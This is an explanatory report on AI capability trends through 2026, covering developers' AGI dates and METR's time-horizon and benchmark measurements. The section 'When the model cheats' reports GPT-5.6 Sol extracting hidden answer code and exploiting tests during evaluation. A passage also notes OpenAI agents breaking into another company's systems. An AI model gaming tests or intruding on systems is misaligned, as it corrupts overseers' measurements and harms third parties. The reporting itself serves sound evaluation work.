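# Are AI capability trends through 2026 on pace for developers' pre-2030 AGI dates?

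## What AI developers have said about AGI before 2030

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) have published widely quoted dates for AGI or for milestones toward it, most of them before 2030. At the end of 2026, the heads of these companies still described AGI as near but not yet achieved.

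A date can be a target, a forecast or a planning premise. A target is what a developer aims to build by that date. A forecast is what someone expects to happen by then, ideally with a probability. A planning premise is what planners treat as possible by then, so that they are ready if it happens. Readers easily confuse these. For example, when OpenAI announced a goal for March 2028, a reporter for The Information called it a "very specific prediction".

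### The dates of 2025

The most quoted dates come from 2025. Anthropic (2025) gave one on 6 March in a submission to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for advice on a national AI plan. The company reworded it in a summary on its website, cited below as Anthropic's web summary. In April, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AGI. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted two dates on X. timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces the opening paragraph of his post.

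| Date | Source | Exact words | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration" | Forecast, with a deadline of January 2029 |
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Planning premise, offered to the government |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, web summary | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Forecast |
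| April 2025 | Shah and colleagues | "we find it plausible that they will be developed by 2030" | Planning premise |
| October 2025 | Altman, in timkellogg.me | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | Target |
| October 2025 | Altman, in timkellogg.me | "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | Target |

Anthropic's three sentences differ more than they first appear to. If powerful AI (Anthropic's preferred term, defined below) arrived in mid-2028, the first sentence would be right, the second would still be consistent with the outcome because it only gives an earliest date, and the third would be wrong by more than a year. Anyone judging Anthropic's prediction has to say which sentence they mean, and press accounts usually leave this out.

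OpenAI set its targets in place of an AGI date. Asked on a livestream on 28 October 2025 when AGI would happen, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He said OpenAI would rather build an automated AI researcher and define what that means than satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. In the post a day later, he called both dates "internal goals" and warned, "We may totally fail at this goal." His livestream comment on the nearer date had been closer to a forecast. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying only that "we think it is plausible".

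The dates have not changed since then, but the descriptions have shifted a little. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the intern would significantly speed up human research and the 2028 system would be a fully autonomous researcher that can run independent projects. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the 2028 system as one that can "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning (the technique behind current AI models) and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend). The two descriptions are compatible, because a supervised system can still run its own projects, but the later one is easier to meet.

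The same post defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also declared the September target met, based on OpenAI's own measurements. The definition would have been more useful to outsiders a year earlier. The March 2028 target has the same weakness so far, because the post doesn't name a test that the automated researcher must pass.

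Shah and colleagues needed a date for another reason. They were choosing which safety measures to work on, and some promise stronger guarantees but may not be ready in time. They are "highly uncertain" about when powerful systems will arrive. Because it could happen by 2030, they think their measures should be "anytime", meaning that Google DeepMind could put them in place quickly whenever it needed them.

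Why 2030 and not 2035? Shah and colleagues give two modest reasons. Five years is about as far ahead as they can make informed estimates of the things that drive progress, and planning much further in so fast a field is hard. Their argument then has three steps:

1. Past gains in AI capability came from large increases in computing power, in data and in algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing).
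2. Those three inputs can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates until 2030.
3. That growth is likely to keep producing meaningful gains.

The argument supports continued progress with no obvious barrier, but it does not establish how far that progress will go or that AGI will arrive by 2030. The paper also calls it plausible that AI systems that automate research would help build better AI systems, which would automate more research. This loop, known as recursive self-improvement, could shorten the time to AGI.

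### What the leaders said in 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shortened his AGI forecast during 2026, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take a year. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years. Taken at face value, the latest date in his forecast moved about twenty months earlier between June and October, from mid-2031 to October 2029.

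The shift in Hassabis's forecast may be less neat than that. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, puts Hassabis's latest window at roughly 2028 or 2029 but notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. The reasons for the shift are also hard to assess from outside. One reason, according to 澎湃新闻, is progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs. That progress seems weak support for a claim about general intelligence, because Isomorphic had not yet tested a drug in people and planned to apply for its first trial by the end of 2026.

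Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who co-wrote the 2025 safety paper, has for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. He means a minimal AGI, a system that can do the cognitive things a typical person can do, which is a lower bar than expert performance. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the laboratory launched a research institute in September on the view that AGI is close. The institute will study questions ranging from safety to how people will share in AI-driven growth.

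Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has become less specific about dates and more worried about speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws describe the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power. Counted from June 2026, a year or two means mid-2027 to mid-2028, somewhat later than the "early 2027" on Anthropic's website. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he reported that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He wanted to slow down, hoping to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. In his latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he writes that AI is passing human ability "in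 domain after domain" and proposes legal limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement.

Altman's latest statement is the most dramatic and the hardest to test. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Sanders notes that it has no agreed threshold or set date, so nothing that happens in 2028 or 2029 could show the remark to be false. Altman also said that it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. OpenAI's March 2028 target is still the better claim to judge the company by.

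Altman also used the podcast to call for limits on how far and how fast recursive self-improvement may go. A week earlier, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers may now miss their AGI dates on purpose. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. In the summer, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems. A six-week delay hardly matters to a date in 2028, but a slowdown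 as long as the one Amodei hopes for would.

### What a late arrival would and would not refute

Suppose that 1 January 2031 comes and nobody has built AGI. Were Shah and colleagues wrong to plan for 2030?

Preparing for AGI by 2030 is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that AGI arrives by then, L is the loss that preparation would prevent if it did, and C is the cost of preparing in time. If p were 20% and L were a hundred times C (both numbers are invented for illustration), the expected benefit would be twenty times the cost, even though there would be an 80% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2030. If it didn't arrive, preparing would not have been a mistake, just as buying fire insurance isn't a mistake in a year without a fire. That single outcome would also tell you very little about whether the 20% estimate was right.

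A planning premise can still be criticized. Someone could show that arrival by 2030 was never plausible given what people knew in 2025, for instance because computing power could not have kept growing. Shah and colleagues also consider how their plan might fail. If current methods stop improving, much of their research loses its relevance, but the plan fails "relatively gracefully" because there is less danger to guard against. If a new approach replaces current methods, they would have to rethink the plan from scratch. The plan therefore depends more on AGI coming from current methods than on its arriving by 2030.

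A forecast is easier to test, at least when it comes with a probability, because it can then be scored. The Brier score, for example, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving by 2028 would score (1 − 0.65)², or about 0.12, if it arrives in time, and 0.65², or about 0.42, if it doesn't. A miss would count against the forecaster but wouldn't refute the forecast, since an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three. Legg, at 50%, would score 0.25 either way. Hassabis attaches no probability to his two to three years, so one can only check whether AGI arrives within that window.

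A target is the easiest kind of statement to refute. If people agree on what counts as an automated AI researcher, they will be able to tell on 1 April 2028 whether OpenAI has one. If it doesn't, the reason will be harder to establish, since progress could have slowed, or the company could have run short of computing power or held back for safety. Meeting the target would not amount to achieving AGI.

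### One system, several definitions

An AI agent could do expert software work yet be unable to learn an ordinary office job, which leaves open whether it would count as AGI. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. It might take over a large program it has never seen, find the faults and rebuild the program in a day. In an average company's payroll office, however, the same agent might never learn which manager's approvals need chasing, or remember in the third week what a colleague corrected in the first.

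An agent that could do only software work would not be AGI by OpenAI's long-standing definition. Longterm Wiki, summarising a *TIME* article of January 2025, gives that definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Software is a valuable part of the economy, but far from most of it. The same agent might still go far towards meeting OpenAI's 2028 target, because so much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments. OpenAI could therefore meet that target with a system that isn't AGI by its own definition.

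Google DeepMind's safety paper, by Shah and colleagues, uses the term Exceptional AGI for a system that performs at or above "the 99th percentile of skilled adults" on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The payroll failure counts against the agent under this definition too, since one trade is not a wide range. It is less clear how much learning the definition requires. The paper borrows its scale from Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, whose 2023 version includes learning new skills among the tasks. But Shah and colleagues judge that current systems are much weaker than people at learning as they go, and they leave the strongest forms of such learning for a later plan. They seem to allow for a system that is exceptional at most tasks before it can learn the way a new employee does.

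Anthropic's powerful AI has four properties in the Anthropic submission:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.
- It can use every interface open to a person doing digital work, from video to mouse and keyboard.
- It reasons through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

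The software agent lacks the first of the four properties. A version that was as good at biology and engineering as it is at code, and could run a laboratory, would arguably meet the definition even if it still had the payroll problem. The list compares the system to "a highly capable employee", which suggests someone who learns on the job, but none of the four properties requires that. Anthropic could therefore announce powerful AI with some justification while the payroll office still needed to hire people.

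Hassabis would not count even the wider version as AGI. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which surely include learning an unfamiliar job. Hassabis has also suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. Legg's standard is lower, but a system that can't learn an unfamiliar job would fail it too, because a typical person can learn payroll.

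Two developers can name the same year and mean very different systems. Part of the gap between Amodei's dates (mid-2027 to mid-2028) and Hassabis's (late 2028 to late 2029) may be that Hassabis has a more capable system in mind, rather than that he expects slower progress.

### Commercial interest and outside measurement

Developers have a financial interest in early dates. A company that investors expect to build AGI soon can raise more money, and on better terms, than one that promises it for the 2040s. OpenAI announced its targets on the day it finished converting to a public benefit corporation, which opened new ways to raise capital, as TechCrunch pointed out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the related complaint that Anthropic's chief executive offered a plan for regulating the industry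 while the company was preparing to go public and telling investors of a potential $30 trillion market.

The developers' dates are not necessarily advertising. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei published his November essay, with its delay and speed limits. One morning's trading proves little about motives, but it suggests that investors don't simply reward haste. The company leaders' forecasts have also been more accurate than one would expect of advertising. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found the leaders too optimistic, but "only a little".

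Still, developers have a stake in the outcome, and they set the date, define AGI and announce the result, so even their honest statements are not enough evidence on their own. Outside measurement can reveal what those statements leave out. In November 2026, while Amodei was publicly asking for a slower pace, an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

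Much of that measurement relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems that evaluators use to score successive models. Benchmarks work best for verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, including much of coding and mathematics. A computer can't quickly check whether an agent has chosen a good research direction or settled into a payroll office. The outside evidence is therefore strongest for the kind of work the agent in the example does well and weakest for the kind it fails at.

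## How long a task AI can finish: METR's time horizon

The best-known outside measure of AI progress comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI agents can do on their own. For each model, METR estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task the model should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. Some of the developers' goals are also stated in terms of time, so a horizon of 12 hours is easier to compare with them than a score of 80% on a fixed test. OpenAI's research intern had to manage tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and Anthropic's powerful AI would work on its own for hours, days or weeks.

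METR's chart of these horizons has been unusually influential. Nathan Witkin writes in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it has helped build support for slowing AI development.

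### How METR arrives at the number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method in March 2025. METR's latest detailed description of its task set, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), covers 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure, so all are verifiable tasks.

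METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from distorting the result. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as two hours long. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

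Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its work step by step. The model attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process usually takes at least a week or two.

METR then looks for the curve that best relates success to task length. It uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. Length goes on a logarithmic scale, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten hours to twenty. The formula appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note by Alexander Barry, and simplifies to:

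p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose that an agent makes six attempts at each of four tasks, with these invented results:

| Length of task for a person | Successes in six runs | Success rate on the best-fitting curve |
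|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 97% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 86% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 51% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 15% |

The curve that best fits these results has an h of about 4.2 hours and a β of about 1.3. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore about 4.2 hours, and its 80% horizon is 4.2 × (1/4)^(1/1.3), or about 1.4 hours.

Many of METR's tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so the actual calculation gives less weight to each task in a large family. A task from a family of four counts half as much as a standalone task. METR also repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the families, tasks and runs, and derives a confidence interval from the spread of the results.

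### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a model's time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work alone for 12 hours. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Agents often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

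The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks, many of which a model completes either every time or never. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying after a failure therefore helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at one task all had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's type of curve would predict if the runs were independent.

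The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, like freelancers or new hires, so an employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner. METR therefore warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work. An agent that never learns how a payroll office operates could still have a very long horizon, because no METR task depends on what a colleague said three weeks ago.

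A long horizon in software doesn't guarantee a long one elsewhere. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The measure hardly works in some fields. When METR tried it on questions about videos, the time a person needed poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Even within software, agents do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do.

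A developer also can't lengthen a model's time horizon by adding up small jobs. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many copies of an AI could solve them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

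### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In Time Horizon 1.1, recent growth looks even faster. The table gives METR's doubling times on the original 170 tasks and the current 228, with the yearly growth each implies.

| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
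|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 170 tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 170 tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 228 tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 170 tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| From 2024 | 228 tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth since 2023 is faster than the long-run average on both task sets, so the speed-up doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks, but the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days does. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 89-day figure deserves the most caution, because it covers the shortest period and METR reports no confidence interval for it.

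These are the horizons of some leading models in *Time Horizon 1.1*:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
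| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled the last of these figures in February 2026. METR first put its horizon at about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. The old calculation penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat and lengthened the strongest models' 50% horizons. Without the penalty, Opus 4.6's horizon came to 11 hours and 59 minutes. That figure is still very uncertain. Barry writes that METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere from 6 to 24 hours.

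By then METR was running short of tasks that were hard enough. A METR employee reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Opus 4.6 had at least once solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and solved four of them reliably. The employee no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail at 24-hour tasks half the time at the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

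METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with additional tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment.

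A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between METR's figures of 89 and 131 days. Growth has therefore stayed fast, but the figure gives no sign of a further speed-up. If a working week is 40 hours, reaching it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes about 1.7 doublings. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would have reached a working week in February 2027, but METR had reported that length by November 2026. The seven-month trend now looks too slow, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

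The data so far can't rule out that the trend will level off. When METR compared several curves in 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would approach infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown. That is a fair reason for not drawing one, but the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential.

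### How much to trust the longest horizons

METR's evidence is weakest for long tasks, which are the most relevant to the developers' goals. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original set. METR timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

The estimates are rough. Barry calculates that 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three. Random errors of this size tend to inflate the longest horizons, because the tasks with the highest estimates include a disproportionate share of overestimates. A model that solves those tasks gets credit for more hours than it should.

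To estimate how much errors in the task lengths matter, Barry added more random error, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The result suggests that removing the error would lower leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a possible range of 0% to 60%. A simpler check capped all task lengths at eight hours. This lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly exaggerated lengths can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

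The shape of the curve can also lower a model's score when its results improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be trivial for it. When Barry replaced all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve can allow for failures on very easy tasks only by sloping gently, which pushes the 50% point out to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for longer and then fall steeply, reaching 50% sooner. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

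A few tasks can also change the result a lot. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop is mainly noise from the small number of tasks. But if the improvement on RE-Bench is real, it is highly relevant to OpenAI's 2028 target, because these tasks resemble an AI researcher's work.

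Most of these corrections would shorten the top models' 50% horizons but change the trend much less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were half of METR's figure and GPT-4's were right, the growth between the two models would imply a doubling about every 5.2 months instead of every 4.5. If every horizon were half as long as METR reports, AI would reach any given task length one doubling later. At the latest rate, that is a delay of less than four months, which hardly matters to a date in 2028. A bias that grew with each new model would matter more, and it is hard to rule out because few long tasks have measured human times.

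### Whether every doubling means the same

METR's method assumes that tasks become steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian, of the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's data. They used item-response theory, a statistical method behind many school tests, which estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the same set of answers. They treated METR's 228 tasks as the questions and 26 AI models as the students.

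They found that tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task was about as hard for AI as a 3-minute one. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger improvement, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

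Nguyen and Fithian then built two statistical models that allow for this flat stretch. They tested the models by hiding some task families and predicting which of the hidden tasks each AI would solve. Both models beat a METR-style baseline on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were largely from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest AIs, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the chart than on the horizons of 2025 and 2026.

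Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the current relationship between task length and difficulty should hold for longer tasks. If 40-hour and 200-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI, a modest improvement in the models will greatly lengthen their horizons. If difficulty rises sharply at some length, horizons will stall even as the models keep improving. METR's new long tasks extend the scale into the range where this relationship is still unknown.

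Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Lewis argues that no measure of AI has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so nobody can properly say whether AI capability itself is "improving exponentially" or hitting a wall.

Nguyen and Fithian's results lend Lewis some support. Their method also gives each AI an ability score that isn't based on hours, and the logarithm of METR's horizon follows that score almost perfectly. Ability on this scale has therefore risen at a roughly steady pace, and the growth is exponential only when the score is converted into hours. Both descriptions fit the same data, so the word "exponential" alone is poor evidence that AGI is near.

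Lewis's objection has less force against goals stated in hours. To judge whether an agent can do research tasks that take people several days, one can test it on tasks of that length and accurately count its successes. It doesn't matter whether the step from one day to two equals the step from two to four. The objection is stronger against AGI dates, because nobody has shown that any particular horizon amounts to AGI.

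### When the model cheats

Cheating made it hard for METR to count genuine successes when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before the model's release. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

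METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Dropping those runs gives about 71 hours, according to Tabbit's *METR*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that dropping them discards data from some of the most informative tasks.

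The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the latest rate. None of the statistical choices Barry examined makes nearly as large a difference.

Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate what a model is able to do, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. For judging the developers' dates, counting it as a failure seems better, because a laboratory can't hand its research to a system that copies the expected answer, however capable that system might be when it doesn't cheat. But if newer models cheat more often, their horizons will rise more slowly under this rule than their abilities, and the chart could show a slowdown that isn't there. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of a task probably affect how often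 a model cheats, so the result depends on the test as well as the model.

This evaluation was also not fully independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Since the team approved a post that reports a record rate of cheating, OpenAI probably did not use this power to hide the main problem.

### Horizons without measurements

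Between May and November, when METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, some analysts estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which statistically combines many benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) cites one such estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September, at an 80% success rate. Naam notes that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading.

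Part of that gap comes from the estimate Naam cites, not from METR's measurements. In March, METR measured Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at a little over an hour. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached four or five hours by September, about a sixth of Naam's figure. That would still leave a gap of more than twentyfold between METR's tasks and OpenAI's everyday work, but this smaller gap is the fairer one to use against METR's chart because it starts from what METR measured.

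## Benchmark scores and whether they are speeding up

METR's time horizons are based on a few hundred tasks, mostly in software. Benchmarks cover more subjects, so they can help show whether the faster growth on METR's chart also appears elsewhere. No single benchmark can do this for long, because models soon score near the maximum. Scores collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show this happening on two well-known tests. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and FrontierMath consists of research-level math problems.

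| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 31% | not listed |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 49% | 0% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 76–77% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85% | 25% |

GPQA offers four answers to each question, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. GPT-4 scored barely above this floor. FrontierMath's floor is zero, and GPT-4o's score there doesn't show whether it nearly solved some problems or understood none. By mid-2025, the top GPQA scores had little room left to rise. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 on GPQA by two points, although GPT-5 solved twice as many FrontierMath problems. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them, and its curve then flattens whether or not AI is still improving.

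### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the floor and the ceiling by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, described the method, which they developed with funding from Google DeepMind. They give each model one number for its capability (C). Each benchmark gets a difficulty (D) and a slope (a), which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside the adjustment for guessing, the expected score is:

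score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same kind of logistic curve that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose that there are two benchmarks, an easy one with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2, and a hard one with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1. Four invented models, released a year apart, each improve on the last by 15 points:

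| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 125 | 27% | 5% |
| B | 140 | 88% | 18% |
| C | 155 | 99% | 50% |
| D | 170 | 100% | 82% |

Both columns come from the same steady improvement, but after model B, progress seems to nearly stop on the easy benchmark and take off on the hard one.

In practice, only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them all. Not every model has to take every benchmark. If A took only the easy benchmark and D only the hard one, B and C would still link them, as long as B and C had each taken both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues linked about 200 models this way, using about 40 benchmarks.

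Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its published scale. It chose those numbers for convenience, and the zero point is also arbitrary, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The method also reduces everything a model can do to one number, which Ho and colleagues call an oversimplification. If developers train models to do well on particular benchmarks, the index rises with the scores.

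### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and have gained about 15.5 points a year since. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the group checked whether other measures had also sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier data for each measure and compared how well they predicted the later data.

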